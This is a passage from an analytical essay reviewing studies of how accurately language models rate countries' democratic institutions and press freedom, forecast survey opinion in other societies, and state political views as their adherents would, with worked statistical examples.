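| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 82% | 29% |

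GPT-6 Luna is about two years newer than GPT-4o and has the same correlation. Its scores are much less pessimistic on average, but a small average difference can hide large errors that cancel out, and Luna still missed the exact level about half the time. An individual expert would often miss the combined score too, especially for countries like Libya, so this miss rate is less bad than it sounds. Luna and Qwen are cheap or small models that answered without reasoning first, so the best current systems would probably do better than the table shows.

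Luna's overconfidence is a bigger problem than its accuracy. It gave its chosen level an average probability of 0.91 but was right only 52 percent of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its success rate, and Qwen's calibration was between the two. Readers can't see these probabilities in an ordinary chat, but if Luna's prose is equally confident, it will describe Libya in the same tone as Denmark, even though experts would hedge about Libya.

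Weidmann and colleagues found that averaging GPT-4o and Llama reduced the mean difference to about 0.1, because the two models erred in opposite directions. This appears to have been partly luck, since all three newer models in the table err on the pessimistic side, and averaging them would leave that shared bias in place. Even for the original pair, averaging raised the correlation only from 0.63 to 0.64.

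### Press freedom and the developer's home country

The pessimism is stronger on press freedom. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the 117 questions behind the World Press Freedom Index. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders produces the index by surveying journalists, researchers and human rights defenders about 180 countries. Loaiza and colleagues added a country's name to each question and converted the models' multiple-choice answers into a score from 0 to 100, as the group does. They ran the test in early 2025, so all six models are now old.

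| Model | Developer's country | Countries rated below the index | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | United States | 97% | −16.8 |
| Gemini | United States | 96% | −16.8 |
| Qwen | China | 93% | −16.0 |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | 89% | −16.6 |
| Mistral | France | 87% | −11.9 |
| DeepSeek | China | 71% | −5.6 |

For comparison, GPT-4o's gap of 0.28 on a five-level V-Dem scale would be 7 points out of 100. (The paper's abstract gives 93 percent as the highest share of underrated countries, which doesn't fit the 97 percent in its results.)

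The models also underrated countries more when their press was freer. Across all six, the underrating grew by about 2.5 points for every extra 10 points on the index. Falcon had the steepest slope, and its fitted line is about right for a country with an index score of 30 but about 40 points too low for one with a score of 90. Loaiza and colleagues suspect that the training text is the cause. Journalists in free countries can report attacks on the press and criticise their governments, while censorship suppresses such reports elsewhere, so the training text may contain more complaints about Norway's press than the facts warrant.

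There are less interesting explanations, though. If $M$ is the model's score, $I$ the index score, $r$ the correlation between them and $s$ the spread of each, then a regression of the gap $M - I$ on $I$ has the slope

$$r\,\frac{s_M}{s_I} - 1.$$

If a model's scores and the index have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.75, the slope of the model's error against the index is −0.25, almost exactly what Loaiza and colleagues found. Any imperfect model whose scores vary no more than the index will have a negative slope, even if it is not especially harsh toward free countries. The answer options may make the slope steeper. In a sample question about Cameroon, the middle of the five options is "No opinion", which the scoring rule counts as 50 points. A model that chose this option whenever it lacked information would lower the scores of free countries and raise those of unfree ones.

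Loaiza and colleagues define *home bias* as how much better a model rates its developer's country than its usual gap from the index would predict. A model can have a home bias and still underrate its home country. ChatGPT's estimated home bias of 8.1 points, for example, offsets only about half of its average gap of 16.8 points. DeepSeek, by contrast, rated China nearly 20 points above the index.

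The size of home bias is unclear because the paper contains two sets of estimates. The main text gives 11.5 points for DeepSeek, 1.9 for Falcon and 2.3 for Mistral, while an appendix table gives 26.5, 18.0 and −2.9. The appendix figures fit better with DeepSeek's 20-point gap and with the paper's chart, which shows a negative bias for Mistral. In both sets, DeepSeek favours China and the two American models favour the United States.

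Calling this a *home* bias also assumes that the developer's country causes it. China has a low index score, and models are generally less harsh on such countries, which could explain some of DeepSeek's leniency. Falcon and Gemini rated China below the index, however, so something does seem specific to the Chinese models. On the other hand, Qwen was also lenient toward the United States and the United Arab Emirates in a robustness check. With six models and four home countries, the study can't separate the effect of the developer's nationality from that of the training text's language, the state media in that text, or anything else these companies do differently.

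DeepSeek's press freedom ratings were the most accurate on average across 180 countries, but its rating of China was the most lenient of any model's. Choosing a model by average accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that was least accurate about press freedom in China.

### When models agree with each other

Songhori (2026) argues in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* that agreement among models does not show that their answer is accurate. He had four models trace the history of twelve countries using a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue in *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. For each decade, the models listed the main events and then rated the power of the state and of society from 0 to 10.

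Songhori measured the models' agreement about changes between decades with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was close to 0.7 overall on both scales, and 0.78 for changes in the power of the Iranian state. But on that same question, the changes given by Claude Opus 4.8, the only model he compared with V-Dem, had a correlation of only 0.13 with V-Dem's. This is mostly because the definitions differ. V-Dem measures the state's authority over its territory, and rates Iran in the 1880s near the top. The models included taxation and administration in state power, and rated the state as weak. Neither is simply wrong, but a researcher who had only the four models' ratings would have seen agreement and missed that the answer depends on the definition.

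Models can also agree because they were trained on the same books. Songhori reproduces the notes Claude wrote on Britain in the 1830s before scoring it. In them, Claude remarks that Acemoglu and Robinson treat this period as a case of Britain moving within the corridor. When Claude then places Britain inside the corridor, it may be repeating their book's verdict instead of judging the events itself. Four models trained on the book could all do the same. Songhori draws a similar conclusion about V-Dem, whose scores are almost certainly in the training data.

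### Could the models be recalling the scores?

V-Dem posts its data online, and journalists and academics write about it, so a model may score well because the answers were in its training data. Weidmann and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the 2024 release, which came out after the training data for GPT-4o and Llama ended. But institutions change slowly, and only 877 of the 9,041 scores for 2023 differed from those for 2022. A model that repeated the 2022 scores from its training data would have been right about 90 percent of the time, leaving aside revisions between releases.

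The same figure is evidence against wholesale memorisation, since the models were right only about half the time. They may still have memorised some scores, or learned the general verdicts that newspapers take from V-Dem. Every model in the table did worse on the scores that had changed, perhaps because it relied on older information or because countries in upheaval are harder to judge. JEV, Luna and Qwen were trained on text collected after the 2023 scores were public, yet their accuracy dropped about as much on the changed scores as GPT-4o's and Llama's did. If they had memorised the new release, the drop should have been smaller.

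Denney and DiGiuseppe also tested for recall more directly by having models place European parties from left to right by name alone. They used party manifestos as a separate measure of position. JEV's placements correlated with the manifesto scores at 0.62 for parties that a well-known expert survey covers and 0.47 for parties it leaves out. Recall of the survey would produce this gap, but so would having less information about obscure parties. Most of the parties left out were in countries that the survey did not cover that year.

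Memorisation is less likely to affect the press freedom study because Reporters Without Borders doesn't publish scores for individual questions. A model could have memorised that Norway ranks near the top, but not the 117 answers behind the ranking. The large gaps in that study may therefore be a better guide to how models judge institutions when they can't recall the answer. A better test of judgement would give every model the same news reports about events that happened after all the models were trained, so that they couldn't rely on memory.

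If a country has just had a coup, an answer the model recalls will describe the previous government, so it matters whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. The distinction makes little difference to someone asking about a stable country like Denmark.

### Do the indices assume liberal-democratic values?

A defender of China's system could accept every result so far and still object to the benchmark. V-Dem's scales run from illiberal and authoritarian at the bottom to liberal and democratic at the top. If the experts and the models both hold liberal-democratic values, their agreement could reflect those values as much as knowledge of the countries. V-Dem also builds contested elections into all five of its democracy indices, including the participatory and deliberative ones, which sound closer to the consultation that China's State Council Information Office emphasises. The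 Office rejects the view that democracy requires contested elections.

The best reply is to look at the separate indicators instead of the indices. Someone can check whether a country bans opposition parties without believing that such bans are wrong. The Office writes that China has no opposition parties, so on the media bias question it could agree that China belongs in the category where there is no opposition to cover. It would dispute only that this category deserves a 0, and a model can report the category without the score.

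This reply works well for party bans but less well for much of the questionnaire. One indicator asks whether opposition parties are "independent and autonomous of the ruling regime", and experts have to decide how much contact with the government is too much. China's eight minor parties all accept Communist leadership, which a liberal democrat would see as dependence and the Office would call cooperation. Weidmann and colleagues chose their 53 indicators because answering them requires judgement, so their agreement figures mostly concern questions of this type. The objection is therefore a serious one for those figures, but it doesn't show that nothing about institutions can be checked neutrally.

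Shared values also don't explain well how far the models deviate, because a model can apply liberal standards and still be wrong by them. GPT-4o and Llama deviated from V-Dem in opposite directions, and all six models in the press freedom study were harsher than an organisation that campaigns for a free press.

Political scientists also disagree about whether the experts' mood affects their ratings. As Weidmann and colleagues recount, Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that some of the recent worldwide decline in democracy scores may come from experts growing more pessimistic, since more factual measures don't show the same decline. Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues at V-Dem disputed this. If Little and Meng are right, a model that matched the experts' ratings perfectly would also reproduce their pessimism.

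Both disputes are hard to settle because V-Dem's experts give a score without recording the facts behind it. Nobody can tell whether a low rating is based on a party ban or on a general impression. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that models write background notes with references for each country, year and indicator, and that the experts check them. A critic in Beijing could then see which facts led to a score and challenge each one. The experts would still have to check the notes for omissions, because a model biased in China's favor could give a flattering picture using only true facts.

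## How accurately models report what people in other countries value

V-Dem's experts can judge whether a country bans opposition parties, but learning what citizens think of the ban requires asking them. To test how well a model describes citizens' values, researchers have it answer a question from a survey such as the World Values Survey for a given country, then compare its answer with those of that country's respondents.

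Researchers can ask a model about opinion in a country such as Egypt in two ways. In *role-play*, the model answers as if it were from Egypt. In *forecasting*, it predicts how someone from Egypt would answer. Researchers can request either a single answer or the probability of each option. Studies that name no country measure the model's default position, which may be far from Egyptian opinion even if the model could describe that opinion well when asked.

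### Measuring the distance from a survey

For questions with ordered options, researchers often use the *Wasserstein distance*. It is the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the survey's. Let $n$ be the number of options, $F_M(k)$ the share of the model's answers at option $k$ or below, and $F_H(k)$ the same share among respondents. Divided by the length of the scale, the distance is

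$$W = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left|F_M(k)-F_H(k)\right|,$$

which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (everyone at opposite ends).

The figures below are invented. People in an imaginary country say how far they agree that clerics should have the final word on laws, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Distance from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
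| Survey | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 2.5 | |
| Model A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 0.27 |
| Model B | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 3.1 | 0.20 |

For Model A, the cumulative shares differ from the survey's by 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.8/3, or 0.27. Model A matches the survey's average exactly but portrays a deeply divided country as moderate. Model B's distance from the survey is smaller, even though its average is wrong.

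Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, measure the spread separately. They divide the variance of the answers to each question by the squared length of the scale, which gives 0.21 for the invented survey and 0.03 for Model A. They then had Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, answer as members of ten groups, including Germans, conservatives and people from the Middle East. The model's ordinary answers already varied less than people's, and role-play generally narrowed them further, often to a single stereotypical answer. A version of the model trained on Reddit posts by members of each group often overstated how much the group's members disagree with one another.

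Some researchers subtract the distance from 1 and call the result an alignment score. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, did this for 66 countries, and GPT-5 averaged 0.86 when the prompt named no country. A high score doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Model A would score 0.73 on a question where it describes the wrong country. The average answer of everyone surveyed worldwide is a better reference point. For most countries, it was closer to the country's own answers than DeepSeek-R1's default answers were. Naming the country in the prompt improves the score. For example, GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.83 to 0.90 when the prompt told it to answer as a Chinese person.

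### Predicting one person's answer

Predicting individual respondents' answers is a stricter test. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement of real people from the World Values Survey, and asked how each person had answered one of 16 questions. They compared the models with a simple lookup table, which finds similar people in a separate half of the survey data and returns their most common answer.

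The lookup table was right 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.0 to 24.9 percent for the models when they gave a single answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger of two Llama models did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Llama.

This test is fair for a company that wants to replace a survey with a chatbot, but harsh as a measure of whether models have a reasonable picture of other societies, because the table draws on thousands of real answers. Requiring exact matches is also severe on a ten-point scale, where answering 7 for someone who said 8 counts as fully wrong. On average, the models missed by 1.83 to 2.05 points and the table by 1.74. Chen and colleagues present this as confirmation that the models still do worse than the table when close answers get partial credit, which is true, but the gap is much smaller than with exact matches.

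The models did far better on the overall distribution of answers, at least when they gave a probability for every option. But this comparison pools respondents from 63 countries, so errors about one country can cancel errors about another, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of the two swapped groups.

### Stereotyping

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models make group membership predict opinions too strongly. They used the statistic

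$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{total variation}},$$

which is 0 if knowing someone's group reveals nothing about their answer and 1 if it reveals the answer completely. The most striking results come from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Political views explain about 10 percent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the models. For confidence in banks, the real figure is about 1.5 percent and the models' figure reaches 67.

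In the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differ by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but in Sonnet's answers they differ by 74 points. A user who relied on the model would wrongly conclude that education sharply divides people on this question.

Part of this exaggeration comes from prompts that ask for a single answer per person, which can make even a model with accurate information overstate the differences between groups. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of an equally large group agree with a statement. Group membership then explains 1 percent of the variation in their answers. A forecaster who knows these figures and has to give the more likely answer for each person will say "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second. Group membership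 then explains 100 percent of the variation in the forecasts.

If that were the whole explanation, the excess would mostly disappear when the models give probabilities instead. On the World Values Survey, the median excess fell from 0.14 to 0.05 for the larger Llama, but only from 0.11 to 0.10 for Sonnet. So at least some models stereotype, and the more capable Claude model did it more than the smaller one.

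An earlier study, *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025), suggests how the distortion might arise. Psychologists have found that people tend to describe a group by whatever distinguishes it from others, even if the trait is rare. For example, people associate the Irish with red hair because about 10 percent of people of Irish descent have it, compared with under 2 percent of people worldwide. A model with the same habit would describe Iranians by whatever distinguishes them from Americans, whether or not most Iranians share it.

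Jeoung and colleagues asked six models to place the American parties on seven-point scales for issues such as health insurance, and compared the results with where each party's supporters placed themselves. They express the exaggeration as a number $\gamma$:

$$\text{predicted position} = \text{own average} + \gamma\,(\text{own average} - \text{other party's average}).$$

If Republicans averaged 5 and Democrats 3, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 would put the Republican Party at 6, past the Republican average by half the gap between the two groups. The six models, all now old, had average values from 0.59 to 1.66, compared with 0.44 for people who answered the same question about the parties. The human figure is the right baseline because a party's actual platform may be more extreme than its voters, and a model that reflects this isn't stereotyping. The models exaggerated more than people did, though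 the values varied widely between issues. Warning a model about exaggeration, or asking it for reasons, reduced the distortion in most cases.

Differences inside a country are often as large as those between countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the default answers of ten models with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel, and scored how close each person's answers were to each model's. Swedes were closest on average and Bulgarians furthest, with average scores 0.09 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores of Protestants and Muslims were 0.05 apart, and people who lived comfortably on their income were 0.04 closer to the models than people who struggled on theirs.

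Country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, religion and income, together explained a similar amount. Country differences persisted after Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country the same social make-up, so higher incomes in Sweden don't fully explain its gap with Bulgaria. Even combined, country and social characteristics left more than half the variation unexplained, so a general description of "Bulgarian values" leaves out most of the differences among Bulgarians.

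These scores don't test whether a model could predict what a poor Bulgarian thinks if asked to. They also favor cautious answers, because an answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to answer near the middle, had the highest average score.

### Role-play against forecasting

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether "answer as an Egyptian" and "how would an Egyptian answer?" produce the same result. It also tested a prompt that only mentioned where the user was from. The study covered four models, 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language, such as Jordan in Arabic and Kenya in English. For each prompt, it measured how much closer the answer came to the survey results than the model's default answer in English.

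| Model | Default distance (approx.) | Reduction: user's country mentioned | Reduction: role-play | Reduction: forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting was clearly best for three models and made no difference for Claude. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, it beat role-play in all 13 country conditions. This is probably because role-play blends the model's usual stance with that of the country it has to imitate, while a forecast is a claim about other people. The test may understate this advantage because every prompt, including the forecasting one, ended by telling the model to pick the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure.

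Even GPT-5.4's forecasts closed only about a fifth of the distance from the survey. Some of the remaining distance is ordinary disagreement among Egyptians or Kenyans, though the study provides no way to measure how much. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question under each condition, and a single answer can't match the range of answers in a divided public. In the invented country with the clerics, even the best possible single answer is 0.43 from the survey. Gemini's result is less certain than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable forecast for only 79 percent of the questions.

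Jordan had the largest gains, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia were also near the top. Britain, Canada and the United States had the smallest. The models' default answers are further from Jordanian opinion than from American opinion, which leaves more to correct, so the larger gain doesn't mean that the models describe Jordanians better than Americans. Qwen's forecasts for the three Western countries were slightly worse than its defaults, which suggests that it made changes where few were needed.

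Topic mattered at least as much. All four models improved most on religion, where the differences between countries are large and well known. Questions about trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption stayed difficult. GPT-5.4 did not reproduce the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report, and it greatly overstated the trust that Indians report. Someone who wants to learn how people regard their political system would ask these questions, and a model's good record on religion does little to show that its answers to them are reliable.

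Jais, a small model from the region built for Arabic, forecast opinion in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco less accurately than any of the four general models. On average, its forecasts were further from the survey results than its default answers were.

### Values that change

A model can describe a society correctly as it was some years ago. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, followed 40 countries through survey rounds from about 1999 to 2023, using the same map of values as The Economist. Four recent models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8) estimated how each country's population would divide on ten survey indicators.

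When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it between 0.15 and 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. This is fairly accurate, given that the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Iran had the smallest error, at 0.09, and Thailand the largest, at 0.40. The map summarises views on matters like religion, authority and tolerance, but it doesn't show whether Iranians want clerics to govern.

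Most of the models' maps also placed countries about as far apart as the survey does, and where they erred, they placed them too close together. This is consistent with the evidence of stereotyping, because $\eta^2$ rises when a model gives the people inside each country too little variety, even if it places the countries correctly. Daryani and colleagues also asked about whole populations, while Chen and colleagues asked about individuals. A user who wants to know what Iranians think will probably get a more accurate answer by asking for percentages than by asking the model to imagine an Iranian.

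The models were worse at tracking how values change over time. Daryani and colleagues found that each model's picture of a country best matched a survey round that was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7.0 years (Claude) older than the latest one. Some of this lag comes from the method, because there are no future rounds to match, so even random errors can make a model look out of date. Prompts that named both the country and the year give better evidence. With those prompts, the models captured between 45 and 68 percent of the change in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction.

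Most countries drifted toward secular and self-expression values over this period, so a model could get the direction right by assuming that every country did. To check for this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the order of each model's steps. If the model had learned when a country changed, its steps should fit worse after shuffling. Only Gemini's steps fit worse in every version of the test, and Qwen's never did. The models had even more trouble with the six countries that reversed direction, which included India, Jordan and Indonesia. The model made a sharp turn at the right time and covered at least half the real distance in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model.

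Even a model with no lag would be out of date on Iran, because the last round of interviews ended years before Ali Khamenei's death and the war. Nobody can tell from those interviews what Iranians have thought since.

### What respondents mean by democracy

The World Values Survey includes questions about whether things like free elections, state aid and obedience to rulers are essential to democracy. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the answers to some of these questions were among the hardest for models to forecast.

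Two people may both say that living in a democracy is very important and that they live in one, but mean different things by democracy. The first rates free elections as essential to democracy and obedience as irrelevant, which is close to V-Dem's idea of it. The second gives state aid the top rating and elections a middling one, which is closer to the view of China's State Council Information Office that democracy exists to solve people's problems. A model that reports only that both call their country democratic is accurate but omits this disagreement.

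The individual ratings are ambiguous too. Someone who rates obedience highly may mean that citizens should follow the laws of an elected government they voted against, which most liberal democrats would accept, or that citizens should be loyal to whoever is in charge. Or they may call anything they approve of essential to democracy, because "democracy" is a word of praise. A high rating for state aid could likewise reflect a view about the state's economic role or a view about democracy, and Wedgwood and colleagues count the item as both.

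Looking at which answers go together is one way to narrow the meaning. Suppose that in an invented country 60 of 100 people call their government democratic, and 50 of those 60, but nobody else, consider obedience essential. A model might reproduce both totals, so that its distance from the survey is zero on each question, but treat the two answers as unrelated. It would then imply that only 30 of the 60 people who call the government democratic consider obedience essential, when the real number is 50.

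Current tests suggest that this kind of error is common, at least in small models. Libovický found it in the four he studied. Williams and colleagues compared the correlations between survey answers across their ten groups with those in Phi-3-mini's role-played answers. The two patterns had a correlation of only 0.16, while the patterns in two random halves of the human data agreed almost perfectly. The version trained on Reddit posts matched individual questions better, so a developer who looked only at those would have picked it, but it matched the correlations worse, at 0.09.

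Political scientists call a survey scale *invariant* if the same answer indicates the same attitude everywhere. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, who found that the World Values Survey's measures of value orientations are not invariant outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Comparisons between Sweden and Germany are therefore more reliable than comparisons between Sweden and Iran. If a model's forecast for Iran differs from the survey results, the model may be wrong about Iranians, or Iranian respondents may have understood the question differently from respondents elsewhere.

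### What surveys can't settle

People who live under a repressive government may not tell an interviewer what they think. Let $s$ be the share who are truly satisfied with the government, and $g$ the share of dissatisfied people who claim to be satisfied. If everyone else is honest, the survey reports

$$r = s + (1-s)\,g.$$

China's State Council Information Office cites a reported satisfaction level of 90 percent. The true figure could be 80 percent if half of the dissatisfied say they are satisfied, or 50 percent if four in five do. An ordinary survey measures only reported satisfaction, so political scientists use list experiments to try to estimate what share of dissatisfied people hide their opinion. In these experiments, respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

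The difference between what people tell surveys and what they privately think affects how researchers score models. If 90 percent of people told a survey they were satisfied but the true figure were 50 percent, a model that answered 50 percent would be 0.40 away from the survey on a yes-or-no question, while a model that answered 90 percent would get a perfect score. The distance measures how well a model predicts what people tell interviewers. A careful answer would therefore be that 90 percent *told a survey* they were satisfied. A user could also ask a model for the public and private figures separately, although researchers could check only the public figure against the survey.

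Some survey answers are missing. Daryani and colleagues found that the gaps were concentrated in politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Nine of their 40 countries lacked at least one component of the map. Wedgwood and colleagues, following common practice, dropped respondents who gave no substantive answer and calculated the percentages from the rest. This loses little information in Denmark, but where criticism is dangerous, "don't know" may be the safest way to disagree, and dropping those answers makes the country look more content than the full set of interviews would.

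The survey also began in a European project, and Williams and colleagues warn that Western assumptions still shape its questions. Respondents can rate free elections, but a multiple-choice form doesn't let them make Khomeini's argument that those who know God's law should rule. Because the survey is decades old and widely discussed, many of its results are probably in models' training data. A good forecast for a country the survey covers may therefore be partly recall, and is weak evidence of how the same model would do on a country where nobody has been able to ask these questions.

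## Stating a view as its own adherents would state it

Surveys leave out the arguments behind a doctrine, so evaluators need another way to check a model's account of those arguments. If a seminary teacher in Qom reads a model's explanation of why jurists should rule and recognises it as his own view, that is good evidence that the explanation is accurate.

### Caplan's test

The economist Bryan Caplan turned this idea into an experiment, the Ideological Turing Test, in a 2011 Econlib post. The economist Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but not the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed to join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters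 than Krugman. He set no pass mark, but readers who were only guessing would give the impostor about one vote in six.

Caplan calls the ability to pass his ideological Turing test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". If someone can explain a position correctly and still rejects it, he takes that as some evidence against the position. This inference works poorly for a language model, because its apparent rejection of a position can depend on the format of the question.

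Passing the test shows that a text could stand in for one written by an adherent. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) similarly describes Alan Turing's original test as measuring whether a system can replace a person without anyone noticing. A model can produce such a text by repeating what it has read, since its training text probably includes many statements by adherents, but it may still be unable to work out what the doctrine implies for a new case. An hour of questioning would expose some of these gaps, while a single written statement would expose very few.

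Failure to pass as an adherent is also hard to interpret. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian describes his attempt to argue as a liberal, which more readers judged a failure than a success. He notes that they already knew he was a libertarian and that he had used little aggressive rhetoric, so they may have objected to his tone more than to his arguments. A chatbot's tidy prose could similarly give it away, so asking judges whether they agree with a statement is fairer than asking whether a real adherent wrote it.

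### How well people do

In *The ideological turing test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 1,200 people in the UK, 200 from each side of the debates over Brexit, covid vaccines and veganism. Each person gave reasons for and against their own position, and people on the other side rated how much they agreed with them. An argument passed if opponents agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from people who really held the view. Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. Participants who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, though this doesn't show whether understanding leads to respect or the other way round.

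An American experiment, described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, was closer to Caplan's original. In 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican, so about half had to pretend. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. Both groups could earn a bonus for doing well. The readers did no better than chance, even when the writer claimed to belong to their own party.

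This is a strong result for the writers, but the test may have been too easy. Republicans were no better at spotting fake Republicans than fake Democrats, which suggests that a short statement gives even an insider few clues. A statistical text classifier identified about 70 percent of the statements correctly, so the fakes did differ from the real ones in ways that readers missed. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a judge in 2024, and it labeled statements as real even more often than people did. The researchers mention a study by Mike Yeomans in which people did badly at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

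All these participants were describing people in their own country, whose arguments they had heard for years. An American explaining the guardianship of the jurist, or an Iranian explaining the American Republican Party, would probably do much worse. A model could do better than these outsiders and still explain the view much less well than an adherent would.

### Coverage and validity

The Ideological Turing Test judges one view at a time. When someone asks a model an open question, such as who should have the final word on a country's laws, the answer may need to include several views. Wu and Bodhwani separate two ways in which it can go wrong. Let $H$ be the set of views that people in the relevant population hold or consider defensible, and $M$ the set of views in the model's answer. Then

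$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}.$$

Coverage is the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the views it includes that people actually hold. Suppose the people of an invented country hold five views about who should make the final decision on laws.

| View | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Jurists, because they know God's law best | Included | Included |
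| Jurists, but only ones more learned than those now in office | Missing | Included |
| Parliament, with clerics as advisers | Included | Included |
| Parliament, with no role for religion | Included | Included |
| The voters, by referendum | Missing | Included |
| Views that nobody there holds | 1 | 5 |
| **Coverage** | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| **Validity** | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

Model A invented the view that clerics should rule because only forceful rulers can keep order, so a reader would come away with a reason for clerical rule that no supporter gives. Model B includes every real view, but half of its list is invented, and a reader can't tell which half. Evaluators also have to remove duplicates. If Model A restated the case for a secular parliament and the evaluator counted it twice, the model's validity would rise to 4/5 even though the answer was no better.

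### When people judge whether a model represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage of views by asking the people who hold them. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on American political disputes and 45 on subjects such as work, family and religion. The judges were 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. For each of three questions, each person wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

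An algorithm used the votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and each group counted as one view. A model covered a view if that group gave its answer an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The model's score is the share of views it covered, averaged over all the questions. Gun control had six views, so an answer that satisfied only those who wanted stricter laws and those with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version that weights each view by the number of people who hold it. Those two groups made up about 66 percent of participants, so the weighted score would be about 0.66.

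The eight models, all released by early 2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure, with DeepSeek V3 highest. An answer that satisfied exactly one group on every question would have scored 0.17. But on the weighted measure, a model that satisfied only the largest group each time would have scored 0.52, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the unweighted score to only 0.69. On the political questions alone, the models scored between 0.22 and 0.36, with DeepSeek V3 lowest.

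These scores don't measure validity, so including views that nobody holds doesn't lower a model's score. They also depend on a high cutoff for a group's average rating. If 60 percent of a group rated an answer 4 and the rest rated it 1, most of the group would feel represented, but the average would be 2.8 and the group's view would count as missing.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge could replace the participants on the political questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted a person's rating of one answer from what that person had written and their ratings of the other seven answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 points from averaging the person's other seven ratings.

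Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and human scores. They calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings at a time, so the other seven models kept their human scores in every comparison. But ranking all eight models by the published predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranked seventh in the human ratings and first in Gemini's predictions. The predictions were off by only about 0.05 on average, but the human scores were so close together that small errors changed the order. The judge can therefore estimate roughly how much an answer covers, but a developer can't rely on it to determine which of two similar models covers more.

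OvertonBench is the closest existing test to Caplan's idea, but it covers only views common among English speakers in the United States. No published study appears to have asked adherents of Chinese one-party rule, Iranian clerical rule or any other non-Western political doctrine to judge a model's statement of their view. Work on imitating Western partisans often measures something other than whether they would accept the model's account of their view. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), for example, fine-tuned an old Llama model on Reddit arguments and scored its comments for credibility, emotional tone and ideological bias. A model could do well on all three and still give reasons that the people it imitates would reject.

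### Training a model to include more views

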